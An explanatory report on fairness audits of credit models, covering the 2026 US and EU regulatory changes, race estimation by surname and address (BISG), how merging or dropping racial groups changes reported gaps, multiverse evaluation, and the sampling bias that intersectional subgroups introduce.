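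Small-business loans will become another exception, though a narrower one than planned. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule of May 1, 2026 removed loan prices, reasons for denial and detailed racial categories from the data that lenders must collect. The CFPB set January 1, 2028 as the compliance date. Researchers using these data won't be able to distinguish, say, Chinese from Filipino business owners or test whether lenders charge one group more.

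### What a gap can prove in a US court

Another rule, dated April 22, 2026, changed the legal significance of gaps between groups in a model's predictions. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a plaintiff can challenge a neutral policy that disproportionately harms one group and has no legitimate justification, without proving intent to discriminate. Such gaps are natural evidence for these claims, since few credit models use race or sex directly.

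Regulation B had recognized disparate impact under ECOA since 1977, calling it the "effects test". In its April rule, the CFPB removed the test and declared that ECOA doesn't authorize disparate impact claims. It argues that ECOA lacks the effects-based wording that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The case for the old rule rests on a report on the 1976 amendments, in which a Senate committee stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims.

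The new rule has been in force since July 21, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit.

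Disparate impact still applies in parts of lending law. The Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and an agency can't reverse that decision by regulation, though it can bring fewer cases. States also have their own laws. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to stop them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). Fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

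ECOA still prohibits intentional discrimination, which limits the corrective methods a US lender can adopt. A lender that set separate thresholds by race, for example, would need to know each applicant's race and would be treating applicants differently because of it.

### Credit scoring and sensitive data in the EU

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Their providers have to examine training data for bias and try to correct it. Lenders that use them have to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

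Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new deadlines for high-risk systems in 2027 and 2028. Agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026* (2026), a guide written before the law passed, gives December 2, 2027 as the proposed date for the category that includes credit scoring.

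The same regulation made it easier to use sensitive data in audits. Its new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In EU law these categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions: synthetic or anonymized data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must secure the sensitive data, limit their reuse and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that lenders using a high-risk system can also rely on the article, but only where necessary to prevent risks such as unlawful discrimination.

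Article 4a lets companies process data they have or can obtain. It doesn't oblige customers to state their religion or ethnicity, so many European lenders will still have no such data to analyze. The deletion rule may also make it hard to check an updated model on the same people.

### Estimating race from a surname and address

When race is missing, US auditors usually estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which regulators have also used in fair-lending enforcement. BISG gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) describes the method and its main assumption, that surname and place of residence are independent within each racial group.

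The auditor starts by looking up the surname in a Census Bureau table, which gives the racial makeup of everyone with that name. The table covers names with at least 100 holders. The next step is to look up the racial makeup of the person's neighborhood. Bayes' rule then combines the two. For surname s, place g and group r,

P(r | s, g) = P(s | r) × P(r | g) / Σₖ P(s | k) × P(k | g),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups k. The Census table gives P(r | s) instead of P(s | r), but P(s | r) is proportional to P(r | s)/P(r). So the auditor can multiply the surname share by the neighborhood share, divide by the national share, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

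Here is an invented case with three groups.

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Share of the neighborhood | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Share of the country | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Surname × neighborhood ÷ country | 0.275 | 1.750 | 0.036 |
| Estimated probability | 13.3% | 84.9% | 1.7% |

Most people with this surname are White, but the estimate is 85% Black because the neighborhood's Black share is five times the national share. In a neighborhood that was 80% White, 5% Black and 15% other, the same surname would give an estimate of 78.6% White and 15.6% Black.

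The independence assumption is only roughly true. Hmong surnames, for example, are much more common among Asian residents of St. Paul, Minnesota, than among Asian residents of most other cities. When a surname is missing from the Census table, the standard method uses only the address.

Loan applicants may also differ from their neighbors. If Black people made up 60% of the neighborhood in the table but 40% of its mortgage applicants, and White people made up 50% of those applicants, the correct probability would be about 70% instead of 85%. An audit of true positive rates has a related problem because it covers only people who repaid. If the groups repay at different rates, probabilities that are right for all borrowers will be wrong for this subset.

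### How inferred race distorts a gap

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. *Cutoff assignment* puts each person in their most probable group, or in a group whose probability exceeds a cutoff such as 80%. *Weighting* counts each person partly in every group, so someone with an 80% probability of belonging to group A and 20% of belonging to group B counts as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B. Both methods can misestimate the gap between groups even when every probability is correct.

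Suppose a neighborhood has 2,000 loan applicants, split evenly between groups A and B. Half of the applicants have surnames typical of A, and 80% of them belong to A, compared with 20% of the 1,000 whose surnames are typical of B. Lenders deny 260 applicants with surnames typical of A (26%) and 140 with surnames typical of B (14%).

Cutoff assignment treats everyone with an A-typical name as a member of A, and everyone else as a member of B, so it gives a gap of 12 points. Let a and b be the true denial rates, m_A the share of people assigned to A who belong to B, and m_B the share assigned to B who belong to A. If the surname makes no difference to denials within a group, the people assigned to A have a denial rate of a − m_A(a − b), and those assigned to B have a rate of b + m_B(a − b). Subtracting gives

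estimated gap = (a − b) × (1 − m_A − m_B).

Both error shares are 20% here, so the true gap is 12/0.6, or 20 points. Chasalow and colleagues derive the same result for people living in one place and conclude that assigning each person to their most probable group pulls the estimate toward zero.

With weighting, group A's denial rate is Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ, where pᵢ is a person's probability of belonging to A and yᵢ is 1 for a denial. That gives (0.8 × 260 + 0.2 × 140)/1,000, or 23.6%, for group A and 16.4% for group B. The gap of 7.2 points is further from the true gap than the cutoff estimate, because weighting assigns A 80% of the denials among people with A-typical names, when A's real share is 240 out of 260, or 92%.

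The general error for weighting, given correct probabilities, is

estimated gap − true gap = −C / (π(1 − π)),

where π is group A's share of all applicants. C is the average covariance between belonging to A and being denied, calculated among people with the same surname and address. In the example, C is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.032, and π is 0.5, so the estimate is 12.8 points too low. Weighting is accurate only if C is zero, meaning that group membership makes no difference on average among people who share a name and address. A model that doesn't use race won't necessarily meet this condition, because Black and White people with the same name and address can still have different incomes.

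Now suppose that lenders deny 26% of people with A-typical names and 14% of people with other names, regardless of their group. This could happen if people with A-typical names tended to have lower incomes in both groups. The auditor would see the same names and denials, but the true gap would be 7.2 points.

| What determines denials | True gap | Cutoff assignment | Weighting | Solving for group rates |
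|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, regardless of surname | 20 points | 12 | 7.2 | 20 |
| Surname, regardless of group | 7.2 points | 12 | 7.2 | 20 |

The last column comes from solving 0.8a + 0.2b = 26% and 0.2a + 0.8b = 14%, which gives rates of 30% and 10%. BIRDiE, a 2025 method, makes the same assumption as this calculation, that surname doesn't affect the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Chasalow and colleagues consider this assumption more plausible than the one behind weighting. It can still fail in lending, particularly for broad groups. For example, Indian and Hmong surnames both belong mostly to Asian Americans, but the two groups have very different average incomes.

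An auditor who doesn't know people's true groups can't tell which row applies. Reporting the gap under both assumptions would at least show how much the gap depends on them.

### Tests against recorded race

Mortgage applications are useful for testing these methods because many include the applicant's race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) used them in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, inferring race from location alone. Cutoff assignment generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the cutoff, while weighting tended to understate it.

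The exaggeration is consistent with the result of Chasalow and colleagues, which assumes a single place. When location is the only clue, the Black applicants the method identifies live in mostly Black neighborhoods. For example, a Black person with the invented surname above would count as Black in the mostly Black neighborhood and as White in the mostly White one. If lenders deny more applications from mostly Black neighborhoods, the identified applicants have a higher denial rate than Black applicants in general.

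Chasalow and colleagues tested standard BISG on Florida's voter file, in which voters report their own race. Assigning each voter to their most probable group overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging voters' probabilities for each group instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Across five racial categories, the average error was 2.3 points with the first method and 1.0 with the second.

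Probabilities are therefore the better choice for counting people, but weighting by them can still estimate a lending gap poorly. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the probabilities add up to the exact number of people in each group, yet the weighted estimate of the gap is only 7.2 points when the actual gap is 20.

### Newer versions of the method

Several refinements improve the probabilities. A 2018 version adds first names, which can help distinguish Black from White people with the same surname. A 2022 version allows for errors in the Census surname data, and a 2023 version adds name lists from voter files in Southern states. Greengard and Gelman (2025) relax the assumption that surname and location are independent. A 2026 method called eBISG handles rare surnames by comparing their spelling and linguistic patterns with those of more common ones.

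All of these methods need a table of names by race. Few countries have one, and the US table covers only a few broad groups. Chasalow and colleagues replace the table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate. A list alone isn't enough, because a name typical of one group can be more common in others. Their list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black.

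They therefore use the lists to sort names into clusters, then compare where each cluster is common with where each group lives. Suppose group A makes up 80% of one town and 20% of another, group B makes up the rest of both, and 17% of people in the first town and 8% in the second have a name from a given cluster. If x is the share of A with a name from that cluster and z is the share of B, then 0.8x + 0.2z = 17% and 0.2x + 0.8z = 8%. This gives x = 20% and z = 5%, which the auditor can use in Bayes' rule. The calculation needs at least as many places as groups, and the groups have to be distributed differently across them.

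In tests on US voter files, the method was about as accurate as standard BISG. Combined with BIRDiE, it also produced nearly identical estimates of gaps between groups. It worked on the 1900 US census, which counted Chinese and Japanese people separately, and on Lebanon's voter registry, which records religious sect. It could eventually support audits by religion or detailed ethnic group, if names are informative about membership.

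The auditor would still need the names, which the public HMDA and ACS files don't include. For now, these methods are more useful to lenders and regulators than to researchers who work with benchmark datasets.

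## How merging or dropping groups changes the reported gap

Suppose a lender approves 70% of 700 White applicants, 75% of 150 Asian applicants and 50% of 150 Black applicants. The reported gap in approval rates depends on how the auditor groups these applicants.

| Coding | Approval rates compared | Gap in points | Lower ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| White against non-White | 70% and 62.5% | 7.5 | 0.89 |
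| White against Black, without Asian applicants | 70% and 50% | 20 | 0.71 |
| Black against everyone else | 50% and 70.9% | 20.9 | 0.71 |
| Largest gap between any two groups | 75% and 50% | 25 | 0.67 |

The lender passes the four-fifths rule under the White/non-White coding and fails it under the other three.

A merged group's approval rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by their numbers. If group k makes up a share wₖ of the merged group and has an approval rate of rₖ, and the White rate is r_W, then

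gap between White and the merged group = Σ wₖ(r_W − rₖ).

Here the White approval rate is 5 points below the Asian rate and 20 points above the Black rate. The Asian and Black groups are equally large, so the gap between White and non-White applicants is half of −5 plus half of 20, or 7.5 points. If 240 of the 300 non-White applicants were Asian and 60 were Black, that gap would be zero, although the Black approval rate would still be 20 points below the White rate.

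The largest pairwise gap changes more predictably. Merging groups can shrink it but never widen it, because a merged group's rate always lies between the rates of its members. Dropping a group can't widen it either. Splitting Asian applicants into Chinese, Filipino and Indian applicants gives a largest gap at least as big as before, even if the lender changes nothing. An audit with nine groups will therefore tend to report a larger gap than an audit of the same model with two.

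For error rates, each subgroup's weight in the merged group depends on its share of the applicants with a given label. Suppose 120 of the Asian applicants and 60 of the Black applicants would repay. Asian applicants make up two-thirds of those in the merged group who would repay but a quarter of those who would not, so they have much more weight in its true positive rate than in its false positive rate. If the model approves 90% of the Asian applicants who would repay and 60% of the Black applicants who would, the merged true positive rate is 80%. If the rate for White applicants is 85%, the equal opportunity difference is 5 points between White and non-White applicants and 25 points between White and Black applicants.

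Merging can also misdirect a corrective method. A method designed to equalize selection rates between White and non-White applicants could raise the Asian approval rate from 75% to 90% and leave the Black rate at 50%. The merged rate would then equal the White rate of 70%, which meets the method's target, but the largest pairwise gap would have grown from 25 points to 40.

### Race codes in the census microdata

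ACS microdata has nine race codes. Six are White, Black or African American, Asian, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander, some other race, and two or more races. The other three are for American Indians, Alaska Natives, and people who named tribes from both groups or gave no detail. An auditor who uses the codes unchanged therefore splits the small federal category "American Indian and Alaska Native" into three smaller groups.

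Hispanic origin is a separate survey question from race, and none of ACSIncome's ten attributes records it. An auditor who wants a Hispanic group has to add that column from the survey file. Without it, Hispanic people are spread across the race codes by the box they ticked. The table shows which groups three people would be placed in under four common codings.

| Coding | Hispanic person who ticked White | Hispanic person who ticked some other race | Asian person |
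|---|---|---|---|
| Nine race codes | White | Some other race | Asian |
| White and Black only | White | Dropped | Dropped |
| White and non-White | White | Non-White | Non-White |
| Race, with Hispanic people as their own group | Hispanic | Hispanic | Asian |

In the opening example, suppose that 100 of the 700 White applicants are Hispanic and the lender approves 40% of them. The other 600 then have an approval rate of 75%. Moving the Hispanic applicants out of the White group raises the White–Black gap from 20 points to 25. If they are added to the non-White group, that group's approval rate falls to 56.9%, and the White–non-White gap rises from 7.5 points to 18.1.

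Researchers usually reduce race to two groups. In *Lazy Data Practices*, Simson and colleagues examined 69 papers that use COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in a Florida county with six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that gave enough detail, 38 dropped some categories, 20 merged some, and one kept all six. Fifty-three papers ended up with only two groups. None of the codings that dropped or merged categories kept Asian or Native American defendants as a separate group. Few papers justified their choice. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer two groups partly because it makes many methods easier to apply and to compare on a benchmark.

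### The federal categories and their revision

The race codes follow federal standards that have changed twice since 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the 1977 version had four racial categories, including a single one for Asians and Pacific Islanders, and treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity. It placed people of mixed background in the category that best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 version split Asians from Pacific Islanders and made self-identification the preferred method. Adult dates from 1994, so its Asian group includes Pacific Islanders, while ACSIncome's doesn't.

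A March 2024 revision of the federal standards for race and ethnicity data combined race and Hispanic origin into one question, added a Middle Eastern or North African category, and required agencies to collect more detailed answers by default. One reason was that many Hispanic, Middle Eastern and North African people were choosing "some other race" on federal surveys. The new standards would let auditors study people of Middle Eastern origin separately, whereas the old ones count them as White. This would also change the White group, so gaps measured before and after the switch wouldn't be comparable.

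The U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) described plans to adopt the revised standards, and the bureau was aiming for the 2027 survey. In a notice dated May 11, 2026, the bureau said the survey would use the 1997 standards instead, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget (2026), which issues the standards, has given agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit plans for adopting the revised version. Existing data collections have until September 28, 2029 to comply, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. The nine codes and the separate Hispanic question will therefore probably last at least through the 2027 data.

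NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that in September the administration proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. The dispute was still going on in November, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). The proposal concerns the ten-yearly census rather than the survey behind Folktables. It would matter most to auditors who estimate race from surnames and addresses, because their surname table comes from past censuses and would gradually go out of date.

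### Race as a fixed label

All of these codings assume that each person has one race and that a column records it correctly. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) dispute this in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that race is a product of history and institutions, and that treating it as a fixed attribute of individuals hides the structures behind unequal outcomes. They want researchers to explain which aspect of race they are measuring and why, not to stop measuring it.

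Hanna and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, perhaps the most debated dataset in the field. Its categories resemble those of the census but treat Hispanic as a race. A journalist who worked on the original analysis told them he didn't know how the county had classified defendants. Police records elsewhere mix people's own answers, state records and officers' impressions, and a person's recorded race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

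The datasets in this report don't always record race as people would report it themselves. A mortgage applicant's race may be the applicant's own answer or a loan officer's guess, and in the census survey, one person often answers for the whole household. Which record is best for an audit depends on the suspected cause of the gap. If loan officers discriminate by appearance, the race they perceive matters more than the one the applicant would report. Self-reported race and ancestry are more useful for an audit of unequal wealth between families.

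Benthall and Haynes proposed replacing racial categories with groups that an algorithm derives from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues agree with much of their criticism but reject this solution because people are still treated according to their race, so an audit that replaced race with something similar could miss the discrimination. Groups based on where people live might also not suit studies of courts or employers, and readers would probably interpret them as races anyway.

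Fairness measures also treat groups as interchangeable, so the largest pairwise gap doesn't show which group is worse off. Merging Asian and Black applicants into one non-White group hides any gap between them as well, even though lenders may treat them very differently.

### Seven versions of Bank Marketing

Age and marital status can also be coded in different ways. Simson and colleagues tested how much this matters on the Bank Marketing dataset, whose label records whether a client of a Portuguese bank signed up for a term deposit after a sales call. They found nine papers that used the dataset and noted which version of the file each one used, which protected attribute it chose and how it divided that attribute into groups.

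The nine papers used two of the four available files. Most treated age as the protected attribute, while others chose job or marital status, and one protected both age and job. The papers that protected age split it into two groups in three different ways. One split compares people aged 25 to 59 with everyone else, which puts students in the same group as pensioners. The nine papers used seven different combinations of these choices.

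Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each combination: a logistic regression and 12 standard configurations from AutoGluon, a package that automates model training. They ranked the models by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, and by equalized odds difference, averaging over ten random splits of the data. As in *Bias Begins with Data*, the printed formula for equalized odds uses only true positive rates.

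They then checked whether different combinations ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.747 for F1 score but 0.04 for the equalized odds difference. In one comparison, the model with the second-smallest gap under one combination had the second-largest under another.

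Researchers therefore have little reason to expect the fairest model in one of these papers to be the fairest in the next. Rankings of methods designed to reduce unfairness were also unstable. Rankings by demographic parity difference were steadier than those by equalized odds difference. Simson and colleagues attribute this to sample size, because selection rates use every record in the test set and true positive rates use only the positives.

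The figure of 0.04 reflects more than the effect of coding, however. Some combinations protect different attributes, and a model with a small gap between age groups won't necessarily have a small gap between married and single people. The models used all the unprotected columns as inputs, so changing the protected attribute also changed the models. Chance probably contributed too. Within a combination, the equalized odds differences of the 13 models spanned only about 10 points on average, so modest random errors could reorder them. Comparing repeated runs of the same combination would show how much of the instability is noise.

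### One model evaluated in 28 ways

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) avoids the problem of changing models by evaluating the same predictions repeatedly. It uses *multiverse analysis*, a method borrowed from psychology in which researchers list the choices they could reasonably have made, run the analysis under every combination, and report all the results. The experiment uses ACSPublicCoverage, the task of predicting who has public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute.

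They varied nine decisions about how to build a model.

| Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Leave out race, sex, both or neither as inputs | 4 |
| Drop some racial groups from the training data | 5 |
| Rescale numerical columns | 2 |
| Group ages into bands | 4 |
| Group incomes into bands | 4 |
| Convert categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| Balance the training and test sets by label, race, both or neither | 4 |
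| Threshold for a positive prediction | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 61,440 modeling pipelines. Three further decisions affect only the evaluation:

- **Grouping.** The auditor compares White people with everyone else, or keeps the race codes separate and reports the largest gap.
- **Dropped groups.** If the model's builders dropped a group from the training data, the auditor either drops it from the test data too or keeps it.
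- **Population.** The auditor uses the full test set, leaves out people with military service or noncitizens, or looks at just one area. The areas are Los Angeles, San Francisco, the region with the most records and the region with the highest White share.

That makes 2 × 2 × 7, or 28 evaluations per model, and about 1.7 million in total. Models trained on every group have only 14 distinct evaluations, because the choice about dropped groups makes no difference for them.

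The equalized odds difference here is Fairlearn's default version, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest of the 28 results was at least 0.9 above the lowest. For 5.80%, the lowest result was 0 and the highest was 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the full test set with separate race codes, but 0 under another evaluation.

Simson and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by searching for an evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fair, which they call "fairness hacking". The company wouldn't have to change the model or the fairness measure.

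### What tiny groups and small areas contribute

A range of 0.9 requires one result of at least 0.9 and another of at most 0.1. Merging all non-White groups into one can produce the low results, because it averages out the differences among those groups and makes the combined group large enough to have stable error rates.

Many of the high results probably depend on very few people. The smallest race code accounts for 0.01% of the training records, and the two smallest together for 0.33%. The data appear to come from California, since they include Los Angeles and San Francisco, and California would have roughly 140,000 of the task's 1.14 million records. At 0.01%, the smallest group would then be about 14 people, with only a few of them in the test set.

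Suppose a model correctly identifies 92% of White people with public insurance and 90% of everyone else with it. If an audit merges everyone else into one group, the gap in true positive rates is 0.02. If it reports each group separately, the smallest group might have only one person with public insurance in the test set. If the model misses that person, the group's true positive rate is zero, and that one record makes the largest gap at least 0.92.

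Testing on one area makes this much more likely. The smallest areas identified in ACS microdata have 100,000 residents or somewhat more, and the survey reaches about 1% of those residents a year. Perhaps a few hundred people remain after the task's limits on age and income, and only some of them are in the test set. If the study's regions are these areas, each test set might have about 100 records across nine race codes. Some groups would include nobody with public insurance, so their true positive rates would be undefined. Software that recorded these rates as zero would report a large gap even if the model made no mistakes about those groups.

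Small areas could also explain the perfect scores. Two large groups almost never have exactly the same error rates, so a gap of exactly 0 suggests a test set with very few people, or perhaps only one racial group.

Simson and colleagues don't separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of the choice of population, so the headline figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Sixteen of the 28 evaluations use a single area, which few auditors would choose for a statewide system, so the figure doesn't mean that two careful auditors with statewide data would usually disagree by 0.9. The range over the other 12 evaluations would be more informative, although those with separate race codes would still depend on the smallest group.

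Tiny groups may also explain a puzzling result from the 61,440 pipelines. Using only the full test set with separate race codes, Simson and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the equalized odds difference each modeling decision explained. How the pipeline balanced the training and test sets explained 37.5%, its interaction with the threshold 31.3%, and the threshold alone 8.1%. Dropping racial groups from the training data wasn't among the ten most important effects.

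Each way of balancing the split produces a different test set, with different members of the smallest groups in it. If the largest gap depends on three or four people, changing those people changes the result. It seems less likely that balancing had such a large effect by changing the model, which was trained on tens of thousands of records. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other random seeds and found similar importance scores, but that would also happen if each seed selected a different handful of people.

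Dropping groups is still a concern despite the finding about training data. One of the five options keeps only the two largest groups, which removes 27.45% of the training records. If the data are from California, the removed records almost certainly include every Black person in the dataset, since Black people are only about 6% of the state's population. Another option removes "some other race", which is 15.81% of the records, and in California that category is mostly Hispanic.

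### When merging is reasonable

Researchers give three main reasons for merging or dropping small groups: privacy, unreliable estimates and convenience. Privacy is a good reason when a lender publishes results about its own customers. If a group has three members and the lender reports that all of them defaulted, anyone who knows who they are learns something private. The argument is weak for benchmark datasets, because the individual records are already public.

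Stable estimates are a better reason to merge groups, but merging helps less than it seems to. In the opening example, comparing White applicants with all non-White applicants instead of only Black applicants reduces the margin of error from about 8.7 points to 6.4, but it also reduces the gap from 20 points to 7.5. The auditor loses a clear finding about Black applicants and gets a borderline one about non-White applicants, whom perhaps no lender treats as a single group.

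Convenience is the weakest reason to merge or drop groups in an audit, though it may be acceptable in a narrow test of a method that only handles two groups. In *Lazy Data Practices*, Simson and colleagues ask researchers to say when a method has this limit, instead of describing the use of two groups as a simplification of notation. For small groups, they recommend reporting the uncertainty and whether the differences are statistically significant. They also object on ethical grounds to dropping groups, because the people removed are often the ones whom discrimination law is meant to protect, and each paper that drops them makes it easier for the next one to do the same.

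Merging groups is sometimes sensible. Combining the three American Indian and Alaska Native codes restores a category that the federal standards recognize and gives the auditor more records for that group. Merging is also safer when groups have similar rates, because it hides less of a difference between them. But an auditor who chooses which groups to merge after seeing the results could pick those that make the gap look small, so the reason for merging should come from outside the audit.

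People without technical training can help with these choices. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a study that asked laypeople how to design a prediction system. Their answers generally led to accurate and fair models, and were particularly effective at keeping groups from being left out. This suggests that leaving people out is more a habit of researchers than something the public would ask for, although small groups remain just as hard to analyze statistically.

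### Reporting every plausible coding

Simson and colleagues recommend that auditors publish results for the whole range of evaluations instead of choosing one. This takes little computation because auditors can reuse the model's predictions and redo only the calculation. Varying the modeling decisions as well takes more computation, but a random 1% of the 61,440 pipelines, about 600 models, identified the most important decisions almost as well as the full set.

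For an audit of the opening example, the first table in this section would give readers most of what they need. It shows that the gap ranges from 7.5 to 25 points depending on the coding, that the low figure comes from merging Asian and Black applicants, and that Black applicants have the lowest approval rate under every coding that keeps them separate. An average of the four gaps would be less useful because it would depend on how many similar codings the auditor included.

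People can manipulate the reported range by choosing which codings to list. A company could leave out the unflattering ones, and a critic could add tiny areas until the range ran from 0 to 1. Auditors should therefore explain why they included each coding, preferably before they see the results, and mark any figure that depends on only a few people.

A simpler safeguard is to publish the counts behind each group's rates, because readers can't work out the Black approval rate from a published non-White one. For each of the nine race codes, an auditor can report the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Readers can use those 36 numbers to calculate the selection rate and both error rates for any combination of the nine groups. Splitting each code by Hispanic origin would double the table to 72 numbers and let readers use the other common codings as well.

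## Intersectional groups and sampling error

An audit that looks at one protected attribute at a time can miss a gap entirely. Suppose a lender receives 250 applications from each of four groups and approves them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| White applicants | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| All applicants | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The demographic parity difference is zero by race and by sex, but 40 points between intersectional groups, meaning people who share values of two or more protected attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) names this pattern after drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In the paper's own example, a model approves all Black men and white women and nobody else. The paper also reports similar, less extreme violations when standard methods were applied to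 a dataset on crime in US communities.

Gaps by race and sex can also add up. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white men, 70% of white women, 70% of Black men and 60% of Black women, and the groups are equally large. The gap is then 10 points by race and 10 by sex, but 20 between white men and Black women. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), tests published in 2019 found that common corrective methods often satisfied fairness constraints on single attributes but left substantial gaps between intersectional groups.

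### How quickly groups multiply

An audit with n yes-or-no attributes has 2ⁿ intersectional groups, and attributes with more values increase the number faster. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups for a European audit that covers three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, but not age.

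The count is even higher if the auditor includes groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as Black women of any age. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) counts groups this way in 2018 ACS microdata.

| Data | Records | Protected attributes | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, California | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| ACSTravelTime, California | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
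| ACSPublicCoverage, California | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 |
| Hawaii and Maine | 13,837 | 14 | 5,772,124,799 |

Most of the groups in the last row must be empty, since there are over 400,000 times as many groups as people. Even three attributes can produce tiny groups. A test set made up of a third of the Adult data contained 12 Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 and two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other".

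### Why the largest gap grows by chance

Suppose a model's true approval rate is 50% in every group, so there is no gap to find. The measured rates will still differ, because each group in the test set is a sample. If k groups have n people each and a true rate of p, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is approximately

dₖ × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where dₖ depends only on the number of groups. It is 1.13 for two groups, 3.08 for 10 and 4.50 for 50.

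| Number of groups | Expected gap, 25 people per group | Expected gap, 2,500 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 31 points | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 45 points | 4.5 points |

The test set has a fixed size, so adding groups makes each one smaller. With 1,250 people in two equal groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of 2.3 points. Splitting the same people into 50 groups would raise that average to about 45 points.

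Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every common summary of differences between groups that they examined, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the average distance from the mean. For the variance of the group rates, they could calculate the bias exactly. The expected measured variance is the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups, so an auditor can subtract the second part:

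corrected variance = Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)²/(K − 1) − Σσ̂ₖ²/K,

where Yₖ is group k's measured rate, Ȳ is the mean of these rates, σ̂ₖ is the estimated standard error of Yₖ and K is the number of groups. If the true standard deviation between groups is 5 points and each rate has a standard error of 10 points, the measured standard deviation will be around 11.2 points (√(25 + 100)). The correction brings the estimate back to about 5.

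According to slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), uncorrected summaries can't be compared fairly across different groupings. A model might seem more unequal by age than by sex only because there are more age groups.

Confidence intervals around these summaries can also be wrong, because bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing records, which adds a second round of sampling noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise twice. When they did this on the Adult dataset, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

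The variance also has a weakness, because one badly treated group hardly changes it when there are many others. If a model approves 80% of people in 49 groups and 50% in the fiftieth, the standard deviation of the approval rates is only 4.2 points, and that figure doesn't show which group has the low rate.

### Searching for the worst group

Checking millions of groups one by one is impractical. Requiring equal treatment of every conceivable group is impossible, because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it misjudges. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule on the protected attributes can define. A model passes their test if, for every such group g,

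P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ γ,

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses.

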